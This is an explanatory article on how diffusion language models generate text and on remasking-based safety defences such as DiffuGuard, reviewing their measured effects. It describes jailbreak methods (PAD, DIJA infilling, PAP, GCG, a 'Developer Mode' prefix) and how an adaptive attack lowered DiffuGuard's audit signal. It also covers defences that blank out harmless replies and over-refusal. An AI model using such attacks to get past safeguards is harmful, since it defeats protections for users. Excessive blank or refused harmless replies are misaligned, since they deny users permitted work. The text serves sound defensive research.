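# Removing harmful tokens without losing useful content: the trade-off in remasking-based safety defences for diffusion language models

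## How does a diffusion language model write, and what is remasking?

A diffusion language model starts from a row of placeholders and replaces them with words over many passes, in any order. It drafts every position of its reply in a single pass, keeps the few guesses with the highest probability, and drafts the rest again. Most language models in use today are autoregressive, meaning they write from left to right, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and choose each token based only on the text so far.

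The reply is therefore an unfinished draft for most of the time the model is writing it, and a safety defence can change that draft. It can turn a suspect phrase back into placeholders and have the model write it again, which researchers call remasking. Such defences appeared in 2025 and 2026, and most of the papers that introduced them report a lower share of harmful replies in their tests. Several defences also cause blank replies, malformed sentences or worse answers to harmless questions. The papers that measured these side effects disagree about how large they are, and much of the disagreement comes from details of how these models write.

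### From masks to words

The placeholder is a special token called the mask token, and models that use it are called masked diffusion language models. The best-known open one is LLaDA, which Nie, Zhu and colleagues trained from scratch on 2.3 trillion tokens (*Large Language Diffusion Models*, 2025). For each training text, they drew a random number *t* between 0 and 1, masked each token with probability *t*, and trained the model to predict the hidden tokens from the visible ones. Because *t* varies, the training texts range from those with one word missing to those with almost nothing left. To fill a gap, the model uses the words on both sides, which an autoregressive model cannot do. They then trained it to follow instructions on 4.5 million pairs of prompts and replies, masking tokens only in the replies.

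To generate a reply, the software runs this process backwards. It starts with the visible prompt, followed by a row of masks whose length the operator sets in advance. Each pass of the model, called a denoising step, gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary at every masked position. The sampler, the code that turns these probabilities into text, picks the most likely token at each position as a candidate and uses its probability as its confidence. The sampler then commits, or keeps, the *k* candidates with the highest confidence and masks the others again. The next step starts with *k* more tokens in place, so the model has more context for its predictions.

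In symbols, following Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Positions*, let $x_t^i$ be the token at position $i$ when $t$ steps remain, $\hat{x}^i$ the candidate for that position, $M_t$ the set of positions that still hold a mask, and $C_t$ the positions that the sampler selects for commitment. One step is then

$$
x_{t-1}^i = \begin{cases} \hat{x}^i & \text{if } i \in C_t \\ x_t^i & \text{if } i \notin C_t \end{cases} \qquad \text{with } C_t \subseteq M_t .
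$$

In the standard samplers, $C_t$ contains the $k$ masked positions with the highest confidence. Under the second line of the rule, masked positions outside $C_t$ stay masked, and positions that already hold a word keep it.

In the example below, a model answers the prompt "At what temperature does water boil at sea level?" with eight tokens. The sampler commits three tokens in the first step, three in the second and two in the third. The confidences are invented. Bold marks the candidates the sampler commits, and "(end)" stands for the token that closes a reply.

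| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1, candidates | **Water** 0.93 | boils 0.71 | at 0.66 | 212 0.41 | degrees 0.80 | **Celsius** 0.87 | . 0.74 | **(end)** 0.90 |
| Reply after step 1 | Water | mask | mask | mask | mask | Celsius | mask | (end) |
| Step 2, candidates | – | **boils** 0.92 | at 0.89 | 100 0.84 | **degrees** 0.96 | – | **.** 0.95 | – |
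| Reply after step 2 | Water | boils | mask | mask | degrees | Celsius | . | (end) |
| Step 3, candidates | – | – | **at** 0.98 | **100** 0.97 | – | – | – | – |
| Reply after step 3 | Water | boils | at | 100 | degrees | Celsius | . | (end) |

In the first step, the most likely number at position 4 is 212, the boiling point in Fahrenheit, but its confidence is low, so the sampler masks the position again. By the second step, "Celsius" is in place two positions to the right, and the candidate changes to 100. With only one step, the sampler would have committed all eight candidates together and produced "Water boils at 212 degrees Celsius." Predictions within a step are made independently, so more steps generally produce better text but require more computation.

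Because these models read in both directions, they can also fill a gap in the middle of an existing text. *Dream 7B* (Ye, Xie and colleagues, 2025) lists this ability, called infilling, among its model's strengths. It is also a safety weakness, because some attacks exploit it by having the model fill gaps around fixed text. One of these attacks, DIJA, recurs throughout the research on defences.

### Why a committed token stays

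Nothing in the worked example could have removed "Celsius" after the first step, even if it had been wrong. The reason lies in the training procedure. There, every token in a damaged text is either the original or a mask; a wrong word never appears. When the mathematics of diffusion runs this process backwards, it treats any visible word as correct. For a step from noise level *t* down to a lower level *s*, the formula that Nie and colleagues use leaves a visible token as it is with probability 1. A masked position stays masked with probability *s*/*t* and otherwise takes a predicted word. (In the example the noise level falls from 1 to 2/3 to 1/3 to 0. Two thirds of eight masks is a little over five, half of five is two and a half, and rounding down gives the five and then two masks in the table.)

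LLaDA's sampler implements this principle by assigning each committed token a confidence of 1, so that it can never rank among the least confident. *MDPO* (2025), a paper on the mismatch between how such models train and how they generate, treats this as a defect because the sampler scores only positions that were masked before the step and so never reconsiders an earlier choice.

The most common harm from this is bad grammar. Wang, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *Remasking Discrete Diffusion Models with Inference-Time Scaling*, give the example of a sentence that could begin "They sell" or "She sells". If the model fills both positions in the same step, it can produce "She sell", and no later step will repair it. They call this "failure to remask". A harmful word is just as permanent, and the model uses it as context for everything it writes afterwards on either side. The tokens committed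 earliest therefore have a large influence on whether the reply ends up safe.

### Blocks and end tokens

The row of masks has a fixed length but replies vary, so the model fills the unused end of the row with end tokens. It learned to do this during instruction training, when Nie and colleagues padded the shorter replies in each batch with end tokens until all had equal length, and trained the model to predict those tokens like any others. According to *The Bitter Lesson of Diffusion Language Models for Agentic Workflows* (2026), an evaluation of diffusion models on agent tasks, LLaDA's software then cuts the output at the first end token. As a result, the preset length hardly matters. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, the instruction-tuned LLaDA scored 75.3%, 73.8% and 75.3% with rows of 256, 512 and 1,024 tokens.

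Because the output is cut at the first end token, the user receives a blank reply if that token is in position 1, regardless of what the model has written in positions 2 to 512.

End tokens are also easy to predict, because the padding made them so common in training. A sampler that picks the most confident candidates from anywhere in a long reply can therefore commit many end tokens before the content is written. Nie and colleagues found that the instruction-tuned LLaDA, when free to fill any position in a 512-token reply, produced an unnatural number of end tokens and solved only 12.9% of the GSM8K problems. The base model, whose training included no such padding, solved 64.7% with the same sampler.

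To address this, they divided the reply into blocks. The sampler finishes each block before starting the next, and within a block it works as in the table above. This method is called semi-autoregressive generation because the sampler fills in the blocks, but not the tokens within them, from left to right. Using blocks of 32 tokens raised the instruction-tuned model's score from 12.9% to 73.8% and left the base model's almost unchanged at 64.4%.

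Block length varies widely between experiments. Nie and colleagues used blocks of eight tokens for their main GSM8K result and a single block of 256 for a harder mathematics test, so one long block does not always ruin a reply. In *Adaptive Steering and Remasking for Safe Generation in Diffusion Language Models*, Lee and Han (2026) ran their safety tests with 128-token replies, each generated as a single block. Block length matters for a defence that checks a reply block by block, as DiffuGuard does, because a block can be a short phrase in one experiment and the entire answer in another.

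### Two meanings of remasking

In this literature, "remasking" refers to two operations, and papers on safety use both. Routine remasking returns unselected candidates to the mask at each step, as happened to "212" in the example. It deletes nothing from the reply, because those candidates were never part of it. Every masked diffusion model does this, with or without a defence.

Corrective remasking takes a token that the sampler has already committed and turns it back into a mask, so that the model predicts the position again. It breaks the rule that visible words are final. Researchers first proposed it to improve the quality of text, with no thought of safety. The sampler of Wang and colleagues, ReMDM, returns each committed token to the mask with a probability $\sigma_t$ that the operator chooses:

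$$
\Pr(\text{token becomes a mask}) = \sigma_t, \qquad \Pr(\text{token stays}) = 1 - \sigma_t .
$$

The choice has an upper limit because, on average, the remasked tokens must not outnumber the masks that the schedule allows at the next step. The sampler fills more masks elsewhere to make up for the tokens it removes, so the expected number of masks at each step is the same as it would be without remasking. With $\sigma_t = 0$, the formula reduces to the standard sampler. The method works on existing models without retraining, and two older correction schemes are special cases of it. Given enough steps, it produced text close in quality to that of an autoregressive model with the same architecture.

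Wang and colleagues offer an explanation for why removing words at random can help, based on a variant that starts remasking only after it has written a complete enough draft. Most of the surrounding text is then in place, so a bad token that is remasked will probably be replaced by a better one, and a good token will probably return as itself or as something equally good.

Random remasking can miss errors and disturb correct words, so the method in *Remask, Don't Replace* (Yao, 2026) checks each committed token against the current context and remasks it if the model now gives it a probability below 0.7. To avoid endless revision, it remasks no position more than three times and no more than half of the tokens open to revision in a single pass. On a newer LLaDA model with built-in editing, this raised scores on 15 of 17 benchmarks and lowered the other two by at most 0.12 points, but it needed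 two to three times as many passes through the model. Yao also compared remasking with direct overwriting, using the same test to find suspect tokens, and remasking performed better in every comparison.

Turning committed tokens back into masks does not in itself damage text, and careful remasking improves it. But a safety defence faces harder conditions than those in these quality experiments. Yao's test looks for words to which the model assigns low probability, whereas a harmful word in a harmful reply may have a very high probability. If the defence remasks such a word and leaves the surrounding text unchanged, the model will most likely choose the same word again. A safety defence therefore has to find its targets by some other signal and must usually push the model away from its first choice. Both steps create risks of damage that a grammar-fixing sampler does not face.

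A second family of diffusion models, the uniform-state models, replaces tokens with random words from the vocabulary during training instead of using a mask. During generation, any token can change at any step.

### The models in the evidence

Most of what researchers know about these defences comes from three open models of similar size: LLaDA, LLaDA 1.5 and Dream. LLaDA has 8 billion parameters, and its instruction-tuned version learned only from example replies, without the reinforcement learning commonly used to align models with human preferences. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained that version further on 350,000 pairs of a preferred and a less preferred reply to produce LLaDA 1.5, which gained 4.7 points on GSM8K and 4.0 on a test of instruction following. Dream, from the University of Hong Kong and Huawei, has 7 billion parameters. Ye and colleagues made it by converting Qwen2.5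 7B, an autoregressive model, with a further 580 billion tokens of masked training. Dream came close to Qwen2.5 on a general knowledge test (69.5% against 71.9%) and did far better at Sudoku (81% against 21%).

Yao notes that neither LLaDA 8B nor Dream has a stage for correcting committed tokens. A safety defence that remasks committed tokens therefore adds a new operation to these models' standard samplers.

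All three models are small and old by the standards of late 2026. Autoregressive models remain dominant, according to *The Tokens Strike Back* (Yusuf, Shin and colleagues, 2026), although diffusion models now compete with autoregressive ones of the same size on some coding and mathematics tests. Diffusion models have also grown. Yao worked with LLaDA2.1 models of 16 and 100 billion parameters, and the smaller one solves about 90% of GSM8K with its native editing. The rule that a committed token is final shaped most of the safety research, but it no longer holds for every diffusion model, because this editing stage can overwrite committed tokens.

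### What the experiments measure

The usual headline figure is the attack success rate, or ASR. Researchers send the model a set of harmful requests, often disguised by a jailbreak (a technique for getting round a model's refusals), and a second model, the judge, labels each reply harmful or safe. With *N* requests,

$$
\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{number of replies that the judge labels harmful}}{N}.
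$$

A lower attack success rate (ASR) means a safer model. *Beyond Token Positions*, by Wang and colleagues, reports ASRs of 1.29% for the instruction-tuned LLaDA and 1.92% for the instruction-tuned Dream on the plainly worded harmful requests in the StrongREJECT benchmark. Their base versions, without instruction training, had ASRs of 86.26% and 66.45%. The instruction-tuned models already refuse most direct requests, so defences need to be tested on disguised ones. Small differences in ASR between papers deserve little weight because the judges differ. Wang and colleagues used Llama Guard 3 (8 billion parameters), while Lee and Han used the later Llama Guard 4 (12 billion).

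Lee and Han also report the empty rate, which is the share of replies with no text, and the broken-sentence rate, which is the share with malformed text. They do not state how they decided that a sentence was broken, so the broken-sentence rate is hard to compare with other figures.

Perplexity is a more general measure of fluency. A separate reference model reads the reply and computes how probable each token was, given the tokens before it. Li, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *DiffuGuard*, used LLaMA-2 7B for this. For a reply of *L* tokens,

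$$
\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\log p(\text{token}_i \mid \text{earlier tokens})\right).
$$

If the reference model gives every token a probability of one quarter, the perplexity is 4. Disfluent text has a higher perplexity. The formula can misrepresent damaged replies in two ways. An empty reply has *L* = 0 and therefore no perplexity, so the average omits it unless the experimenters count it separately. And because Li and colleagues average over replies, a few garbled ones can dominate the result. For example, if 99 replies have a perplexity of 10 and one has a perplexity of 1,000, the mean is 19.9.

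How to interpret a change in perplexity also depends on whether the prompts are harmful. A good defence should change the replies to harmful prompts, and perplexity can fall there even when the replies contain nothing of substance, because a stock apology is fluent. A rise on harmful prompts shows that the defence stops harm by producing poor text instead of a clean refusal. On harmless prompts there is no harm to stop, so any rise means the defence has made the text worse with no safety benefit.

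Over-refusal means refusing a harmless request. XSTest, the usual test for it, contains safe questions that look dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer process. A defence that reacts to alarming words will do badly on it even if its replies are fluent.

Benchmark accuracy is the share of questions with known answers that a model gets right, for instance in GSM8K, the harder MATH-500 or the multiple-choice test MMLU. Lee and Han count an answer as correct only if it exactly matches the reference, so a defence can lower accuracy by damaging either the reasoning or the format of an answer.

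No single one of these figures suffices, and ASR is especially easy to misread alone. Suppose that a model without any defence gives 60 harmful replies to 100 harmful requests. Two invented defences then handle the same 100 requests:

| | Defence A | Defence B |
|---|---|---|
| Empty replies | 90 | 0 |
| Written refusals | 4 | 94 |
| Harmful replies | 6 | 6 |
| ASR | 6% | 6% |
| Harmful share of the replies that contain text | 60% | 6% |

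The judge scores a blank reply as harmless, so each one counts as a success for the defence. With 90 blank replies, the ASR cannot exceed 10%, even if the other ten are all harmful. Defence A cuts the ASR tenfold, but the replies that contain text are harmful just as often as they were without it. A blank reply to a request for help building a weapon may be acceptable, if clumsy. But the ASR counts only harmful requests, so it would still be 6% if defence A also returned 90 blank replies to 100 questions about cooking.

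## How does a remasking defence try to remove harmful tokens?

The DiffuGuard defence changes how a diffusion language model decodes but not its weights, so an operator can add it to LLaDA or Dream without retraining. Li and colleagues released it in September 2025 and presented it at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations. While the model writes, DiffuGuard modifies routine remasking by adding random noise to the choice of which candidates to commit. Once the first block is complete, it checks the prompt for signs of a jailbreak. If it finds them, it applies corrective remasking, which turns most of the block back into masks and has the model write those positions again.

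### Why the most confident tokens can be harmful

The noise addresses a problem that Li and colleagues found in the standard sampler. They recorded LLaDA's predictions for the first eight positions of the reply over the first three denoising steps. The likely words belonged to a helpful answer when the request was harmless and to a refusal when it was plainly harmful. For jailbreaks, words from both were likely at once. In layer 27, one of the network's deeper layers, "sorry" had a high probability at one position and "Here" at another. By the output layer, the predictions were shifting towards either a helpful answer or a refusal.

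A sampler that commits only the most confident candidates can make a narrow lead in confidence at this point final. If "Here" is slightly ahead, the sampler commits it and remasks "sorry", and a refusal then fits badly with the committed text. The recordings come from only five prompts, so they illustrate the conflict but don't show how common it is.

To test the idea more broadly, Li and colleagues replaced the rule with random selection. The model still proposed a word for every masked position, but the sampler chose which positions to commit at random, regardless of confidence. On WildJailbreak, a set of harmful requests disguised with tricks collected from real users, LLaDA's ASR fell from 23.95% to 20.65%. Its accuracy on GSM8K fell much further, from 74.68% to 63.91%.

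Accuracy falls because a random draw can commit a weak early guess, such as the 212 in the boiling-point example. Li and colleagues also found that the perplexity of replies to jailbreaks rose with added randomness in all four models they tested.

### Noise that fades

DiffuGuard's answer is to use the noise mainly at the start. Li and colleagues had found in separate experiments that the earliest committed tokens have the most influence on safety, and confidence-based selection can then look after the quality of the rest. For a candidate with confidence $c_i$ at step $n$ of $N$, the sampler draws a random number $R_i$ between 0 and 1 and computes

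$$
\text{score}_i = (1-\alpha_n)\,c_i + \alpha_n R_i, \qquad \alpha_n = \alpha_0\left(1-\frac{n-1}{N-1}\right).
$$

It then commits the candidates with the highest scores. The weight $\alpha_n$ starts at $\alpha_0$ and falls in equal steps to zero. Li and colleagues used 64 steps, with $\alpha_0 = 0.3$ for the LLaDA models and 0.7 for Dream. Noise can reverse the order of two candidates only if the gap between their confidences is smaller than $\alpha_n/(1-\alpha_n)$, which gives a sense of how strong it is at each stage:

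| Step | LLaDA: $\alpha_n$ | Largest gap the noise can reverse | Dream: $\alpha_n$ | Largest gap the noise can reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.70 | any |
| 32 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.55 |
| 64 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If "Here" has a confidence of 0.9 and "Sorry" has 0.6, and they are the only candidates for a place in the first step, "Sorry" is chosen about 4.5% of the time with LLaDA's setting and about 38% with Dream's. So on LLaDA the noise mostly affects choices between tokens with similar confidence and seldom overrides a large difference.

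The noise also affects only the order in which the model commits positions. If the model's preferred word at every position belongs to a harmful answer, changing the order does not immediately introduce a safer word. Reordering can help only if a refusal is already among the candidates or if the new order leads the model to one later.

The fading schedule costs less accuracy than a pure lottery. These are the results for LLaDA:

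| Selection rule | ASR on WildJailbreak | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Most confident | 23.95% | 74.68% |
| Fully random | 20.65% | 63.91% |
| Fading noise, $\alpha_0 = 0.3$ | 21.00% | 71.65% |
| Fading noise, $\alpha_0 = 0.6$ | 14.55% | 70.74% |
| Fading noise, $\alpha_0 = 0.9$ | 13.35% | 67.25% |

With $\alpha_0 = 0.3$, LLaDA keeps about nine tenths of the safety gain from random selection and loses 3 points of accuracy instead of 11. Judging by the table, 0.3 was probably a cautious choice, since doubling it lowers ASR by another 6.45 points and the GSM8K score by less than one point.

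Both of the higher settings are also safer than full randomness, which is more puzzling. If randomness alone protected the model, full randomness should have had the lowest attack success rate (ASR). Perhaps the model needs randomness to start a refusal and confidence-based selection to complete it, because once "Sorry" is in place, the model is most confident in words that continue the refusal. The experiment does not test this explanation.

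### Checking the prompt

Noise does little against attacks that write part of the reply. The tests included two such attacks, PAD and DIJA. PAD plants markers such as "Step 1:" and "Step 2:" in the space for the reply, and the model fills in the steps. DIJA, the infilling attack introduced earlier, follows a harmful request with sentences that contain runs of masks. In the sample Li and colleagues print, the fixed phrases around the masks even sound like safety advice. These attacks succeeded in 96.8% of cases on average against undefended models.

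The check that DiffuGuard makes for such attacks, which Li and colleagues call an audit, treats the prompt as a harmful request plus a template wrapped around it. The idea is that the model would respond safely to the bare request, and that a successful template moves its internal state a long way from that response. The software first runs the model once on the request alone and averages the internal states, which are long lists of numbers, over all tokens. Call this average $h_{\text{request}}$. It does the same for the whole prompt at the first denoising step to get $h_{\text{full}}$, and then computes the distance between them, called the safety divergence:

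$$
\text{SD} = 1 - \frac{h_{\text{request}} \cdot h_{\text{full}}}{\lVert h_{\text{request}} \rVert \, \lVert h_{\text{full}} \rVert}.
$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two averages. If they point in the same direction, the fraction is 1 and the divergence is 0. Li and colleagues set the threshold at 0.1, which corresponds to an angle of about 26 degrees. If the divergence reaches the threshold, DiffuGuard rewrites the block.

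The attack success rate (ASR) depends heavily on the threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.2 increased DIJA's ASR on LLaDA only from 51.92% to 55.96%, but at 0.3 the ASR reached 96.15%, almost the undefended rate. Most DIJA prompts on LLaDA therefore probably have a divergence between 0.2 and 0.3. On Dream, the ASR rose more gradually at the same thresholds, from 6.94% to 21.92% and then 54.23%.

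### Rewriting the block

The repair works in three stages:

1. DiffuGuard picks positions in the first block at random, 90% of them in the main experiments, and turns them back into masks.
2. At each of these positions, it bans the token that stood there before. It does so by setting that token's logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability, to minus infinity, which makes the probability exactly zero.
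3. The model fills the masks again in eight extra denoising steps, committing the most confident of the remaining candidates.

If $\tau_i$ is the token that the repair removed from position $i$, the new logit for any token $v$ at that position is

$$
\text{logit}'_i(v) = \begin{cases} -\infty & \text{if } v = \tau_i \\ \text{logit}_i(v) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}
$$

The ban stops the model from writing the same token again in the same position. If "Here" was in position 1, the model can still write "Here" in position 2, or "Sure" in position 1. Because the positions are random, the ban affects harmless words in proportion to their share of the text, a feature that Lee and Han later criticised.

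Li and colleagues repair only the first block, arguing that later blocks take their direction from it and that a single repair is fast. But according to their appendix, the three LLaDA-based models wrote 128-token replies in a single block, so the first block was the whole reply, and the repair remasked about 115 of its tokens. These experiments therefore could not show whether repairing the first block would make later ones safe. Li and colleagues list no block length for Dream. In a 512-token reply written in blocks of 32, the same procedure would rewrite only the first sixteenth.

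According to the appendix, the sampler originally commits 128 tokens in 64 steps, or two per step, but the repair has to replace about 115 tokens in only eight steps, or roughly 14 per step. The model predicts the tokens within each step independently of one another. The repair adds eight passes to the original 64, plus one for the audit, and Li and colleagues describe the effect on speed as negligible.

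They also varied the share of tokens that the repair removes. The main setting is 0.90, and the token counts assume a 128-token block:

| Share remasked | Tokens left in place | LLaDA, PAD | LLaDA, DIJA | Dream, PAD | Dream, DIJA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 128 | 93.65% | 98.65% | 99.23% | 99.23% |
| 0.75 | 32 | 88.08% | 63.27% | 76.35% | 22.50% |
| 0.85 | 19 | 79.23% | 57.88% | 54.04% | 14.62% |
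| 0.90 | 13 | 59.62% | 51.92% | 31.15% | 6.94% |
| 0.95 | 6 | 30.77% | 26.54% | 11.75% | 4.05% |

Removing three quarters of the reply barely affects PAD on LLaDA, and the attack success rate drops sharply only when almost none of the reply is left. This is probably because the model uses the surviving tokens as context for the rewrite, and a few dozen words of a harmful answer are enough for it to reconstruct the meaning in other words. If so, a defence that chooses positions at random has to delete nearly everything to be sure of removing the harmful content.

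### Results with and without a safety reminder

Li and colleagues tested DiffuGuard on four models against six sets of attacks. The fourth model, MMaDA, is a multimodal one based on LLaDA with extra training in long reasoning, and it was the least safe of the four to begin with. In the abstract, they report that DiffuGuard lowers the average ASR from 47.9% to 14.7%. The lower figure comes from combining DiffuGuard with a self-reminder, an instruction added to the prompt that asks the model to refuse harmful requests politely and briefly explain why. The averages for each model separate the two:

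| Model | No defence | Self-reminder alone | DiffuGuard alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | 47.14% | 30.36% | 31.13% | 17.50% |
| LLaDA 1.5 | 46.73% | 28.19% | 31.99% | 13.35% |
| MMaDA | 62.73% | 39.65% | 40.40% | 18.34% |
| Dream | 34.85% | 34.01% | 7.57% | 9.44% |
| Average | 47.9% | 33.1% | 27.8% | 14.7% |

DiffuGuard alone brings the average to 27.8%, and the reminder alone brings it to 33.1%. But DiffuGuard's advantage comes entirely from one model, Dream. On the other three, the reminder, a few sentences of instruction, does slightly better than DiffuGuard's remasking procedure.

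The combination works well on those three because each method is stronger against a different attack. On LLaDA, the reminder cut PAD's ASR from 93.65% to 30.58% but left DIJA's at 97.50%. DiffuGuard lowered PAD's ASR only to 59.62% but nearly halved DIJA's, to 51.92%. On Dream, adding the reminder did not help. DIJA's ASR was 14.26% with it, about twice the rate with DiffuGuard alone.

The six-attack average also includes GCG, which adds a string of odd characters to the request. Li and colleagues optimised these strings on LLaMA-3, an autoregressive model. The attack never succeeded against LLaDA, LLaDA 1.5 or Dream, even without a defence, so including it lowers every average.

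To find out which part of DiffuGuard does the work, Li and colleagues removed one part at a time:

| | WildJailbreak | PAD | DIJA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, no defence | 23.95% | 93.65% | 98.65% |
| LLaDA, noise only | 21.00% | 90.00% | 98.08% |
| LLaDA, audit and repair only | 23.95% | 63.08% | 51.92% |
| LLaDA, full DiffuGuard | 21.00% | 59.62% | 51.92% |
| Dream, no defence | 3.30% | 99.23% | 99.23% |
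| Dream, noise only | 2.35% | 98.08% | 80.19% |
| Dream, audit and repair only | 3.30% | 34.62% | 8.08% |
| Dream, full DiffuGuard | 2.35% | 34.04% | 7.71% |

(The last row differs by up to three points from their main results for the same defence, which were 31.15% for PAD and 6.94% for DIJA.)

All of the improvement on WildJailbreak, which is only three points on LLaDA, comes from the noise. Nearly all of the improvement on PAD and DIJA comes from the repair. Dream is a partial exception, since its stronger noise lowered DIJA's attack success rate by 19 points without any repair.

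### What the audit assumes

The audit needs the harmful request on its own, but a deployed system receives only the finished prompt. The algorithm that Li and colleagues give includes a step that splits the prompt into request and template, but it doesn't specify how to do this. In their experiments with PAD and DIJA, they took the requests from AdvBench, a public list of harmful instructions, and applied the templates themselves, so they already had the bare requests. An operator would need a rule or another model to extract the request, and the defence could be no more reliable than that extraction.

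For some attacks, the division may not exist. One WildJailbreak prompt in the appendix describes a dystopian future in which knowledge is being erased, and asks for help preserving a list of dangerous chemicals. The request is part of the story, so removing the story changes the request. This fits the ablation, where the audit and repair made no difference on WildJailbreak.

In *Beyond the Prompt*, Hazimeh, Abdelraheem and colleagues (2026) later ran the published DiffuGuard pipeline on LLaDA and saw DIJA's attack success rate fall only from 97.14% to 94.29%. A failure to separate the request from the template could cause this, though their replies were also twice as long.

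Both of the audit's averages depend on the prompt, and DiffuGuard never compares either with the words the model has written. It could therefore make its decision at the start, but makes it only after the block is finished. If a prompt contains a suspicious template but the model refuses anyway, the divergence is just as high as if the model had complied, so DiffuGuard would remask 90% of the refusal and ban its words from their positions.

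Because of this design, the accuracy results don't show what happens to a harmless reply when the repair runs, as it might if a user asked the model to complete a form or fill gaps in a letter. A GSM8K question has no template to remove, so the request is the whole prompt, the two averages are identical, the divergence is zero and the repair never starts. LLaDA scored 71.65% with or without the repair in place, so the three-point loss comes from the noise. Li and colleagues also checked for false alarms with 500 harmless requests written by GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus and found no significant effect, but they describe the requests only as benign and don't mention templates.

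An attacker who knows about the audit can try to keep the divergence low. Li and colleagues tested this with PAD against DiffuGuard combined with the self-reminder. When they used an optimisation algorithm to find a suffix that reduced the divergence, the ASR rose from 24.42% to 44.42% on LLaDA and from 37.31% to 65.96% on Dream. When they had o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, rewrite the prompts to reduce the divergence, the ASR reached 65.58% on LLaDA and 84.62% on Dream. They conclude that the defence remains robust because the undefended models had even higher ASRs. But on Dream the second attack removed most of the protection, and it needed only a general-purpose model and feedback on the divergence.

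### Which replies counted as safe

GPT-4o-mini judged the replies in these tests. It was instructed to class a reply as unsafe only if it provides harmful content, and to count filler and irrelevant text as safe refusals. This is a reasonable way to measure harm, but a defence that replaces 90% of a reply in only eight steps could produce a lot of filler and still improve the ASR.

Li and colleagues compared the judge with human reviewers on 200 replies from each of two datasets. The reviewers decided whether the model had tried to refuse, a stricter standard than the absence of harm. With DiffuGuard and the reminder in place, the reviewers' ASR for PAD on LLaDA was 21.5%, close to the judge's 24.42%. If the reviewers applied their standard literally, most of the safe replies in that sample were real refusals. This is the best evidence in the paper that the defence does more than scramble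 the output, although the reminder included an explicit request for refusals, which may account for much of the result.

Llama Guard 3, a third judge, gave far lower figures for some of the same tests. It rated 7.75% of undefended LLaDA's replies to WildJailbreak as harmful, compared with 23.95% for GPT-4o-mini. The combined defence reduced harm according to all three methods, but none of them counted blank or malformed replies separately. Lee and Han did, and found that Dream produced many of both when defended by DiffuGuard.

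## What happens to replies when a defence suppresses tokens throughout them?

In the first version of their paper, from May 2026, Lee and Han counted Dream's blank and malformed replies to two sets of harmful requests, with and without DiffuGuard. The first set was JailbreakBench, a public list of 100 requests. They had another model rewrite each request so that an expert seemed to endorse it, a persuasion technique called PAP. The second set was the 520 requests in AdvBench. They added a harmful prefix to each one, a long passage of instructions to act as ChatGPT in an unrestricted "Developer Mode".

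| Requests | Defence | ASR | Empty | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench with PAP | None | 2.0% | 66.0% | no figure |
| JailbreakBench with PAP | DiffuGuard | 6.0% | 67.0% | 33.0% |
| AdvBench with prefix | None | 0.0% | 27.3% | no figure |
| AdvBench with prefix | DiffuGuard | 1.5% | 99.8% | 1.5% |

Without a defence, Dream left 142 of its 520 AdvBench replies blank, and the judge rated none of the other 378 harmful. DiffuGuard raised the number of blank replies to 519, so it erased almost all of these harmless replies.

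The JailbreakBench result is much weaker evidence of damage. Dream left 66 of the 100 replies blank without a defence, and DiffuGuard added one. The 33 broken replies may be all the replies that contained text, but without a figure for undefended Dream, we can't tell how many DiffuGuard caused. The rise in ASR from 2% to 6% is only four replies and could be chance.

The AdvBench counts also don't quite add up. If 519 of the 520 replies were blank, only one had any text, yet the 1.5% rates imply eight harmful replies and eight broken ones. Perhaps "empty" includes replies with a few stray characters, or the judge called some blank replies harmful. The paper also gives the ASR of undefended Dream on this test as zero in one place and 2.00% in another, and no whole number of replies out of 520 gives 2.00%. These discrepancies are too small to explain a jump from 27% to nearly 100%, but they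 make the small differences in ASR hard to trust.

### Accuracy on harmless questions

Lee and Han also tested DiffuGuard and the self-reminder on three benchmarks of harmless questions: MATH-500, TruthfulQA and a subset of MMLU with 1,369 multiple-choice questions on philosophy, logical fallacies and moral scenarios. TruthfulQA has 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. They scored the answers to these with ROUGE-1, which measures how many words an answer shares with a reference answer, on a scale from 0 to 1.

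| Model | Defence | MATH-500 | MMLU subset | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | None | 21.0% | 33.1% | 0.30 |
| LLaDA | DiffuGuard | 17.6% | 31.9% | 0.27 |
| LLaDA | Self-reminder | 19.4% | 34.0% | 0.18 |
| Dream | None | 30.2% | 33.2% | 0.35 |
| Dream | DiffuGuard | 4.4% | 22.8% | 0.11 |
| Dream | Self-reminder | 7.6% | 24.8% | 0.11 |

The models could write at most 128 tokens per reply, which is short for a worked solution and may be why even the undefended MATH-500 scores are low. DiffuGuard lowered LLaDA's score by 3.4 points, or 17 correct answers out of 500. That is close to the three-point drop Li and colleagues found on GSM8K, but it is a larger share of a lower starting score.

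Dream's correct answers on MATH-500 fell from 151 to 22. Its MMLU score fell below 25%, the score expected from random guessing among four options. The scoring requires an exact match, so many replies probably contained no answer in the expected form.

The self-reminder damaged Dream's results almost as much as remasking did, even though it leaves decoding alone. With it, Dream solved only 38 problems. Dream scored 0.11 on TruthfulQA with the self-reminder, with DiffuGuard, and with Lee and Han's own defence, which steers the model's internal states. Three such different methods are very unlikely to produce the same score by coincidence. Something common to all the defended runs of Dream, such as the prompt format, may have caused most of the loss. If so, the comparison with undefended Dream greatly overstates the damage done by remasking.

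Li and colleagues' results also support this. In their ablation, DiffuGuard lowered Dream's accuracy on GSM8K by only about one point, from 77.48% to 76.35%, and accuracy was the same with and without the repair.

### An independent test with two kinds of repair

In October 2026, Yusuf and colleagues published a separate test of DiffuGuard as a comparison for SADDER, their own method of correcting predictions at risky positions. They took 100 requests from HarmBench, another public collection of harmful requests, disguised them with DIJA and PAD, and ran each one three times on both Dream and LLaDA.

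Both attacks place fixed text among the masks, and Yusuf and colleagues tried two rules for what a repair may overwrite. Full repair could replace both the model's own words and the attacker's fixed text after the first mask. Under DIJA, it also added an extra stretch of masks at the end, as the published DiffuGuard code does. Limited repair could change only the positions that the model had filled.

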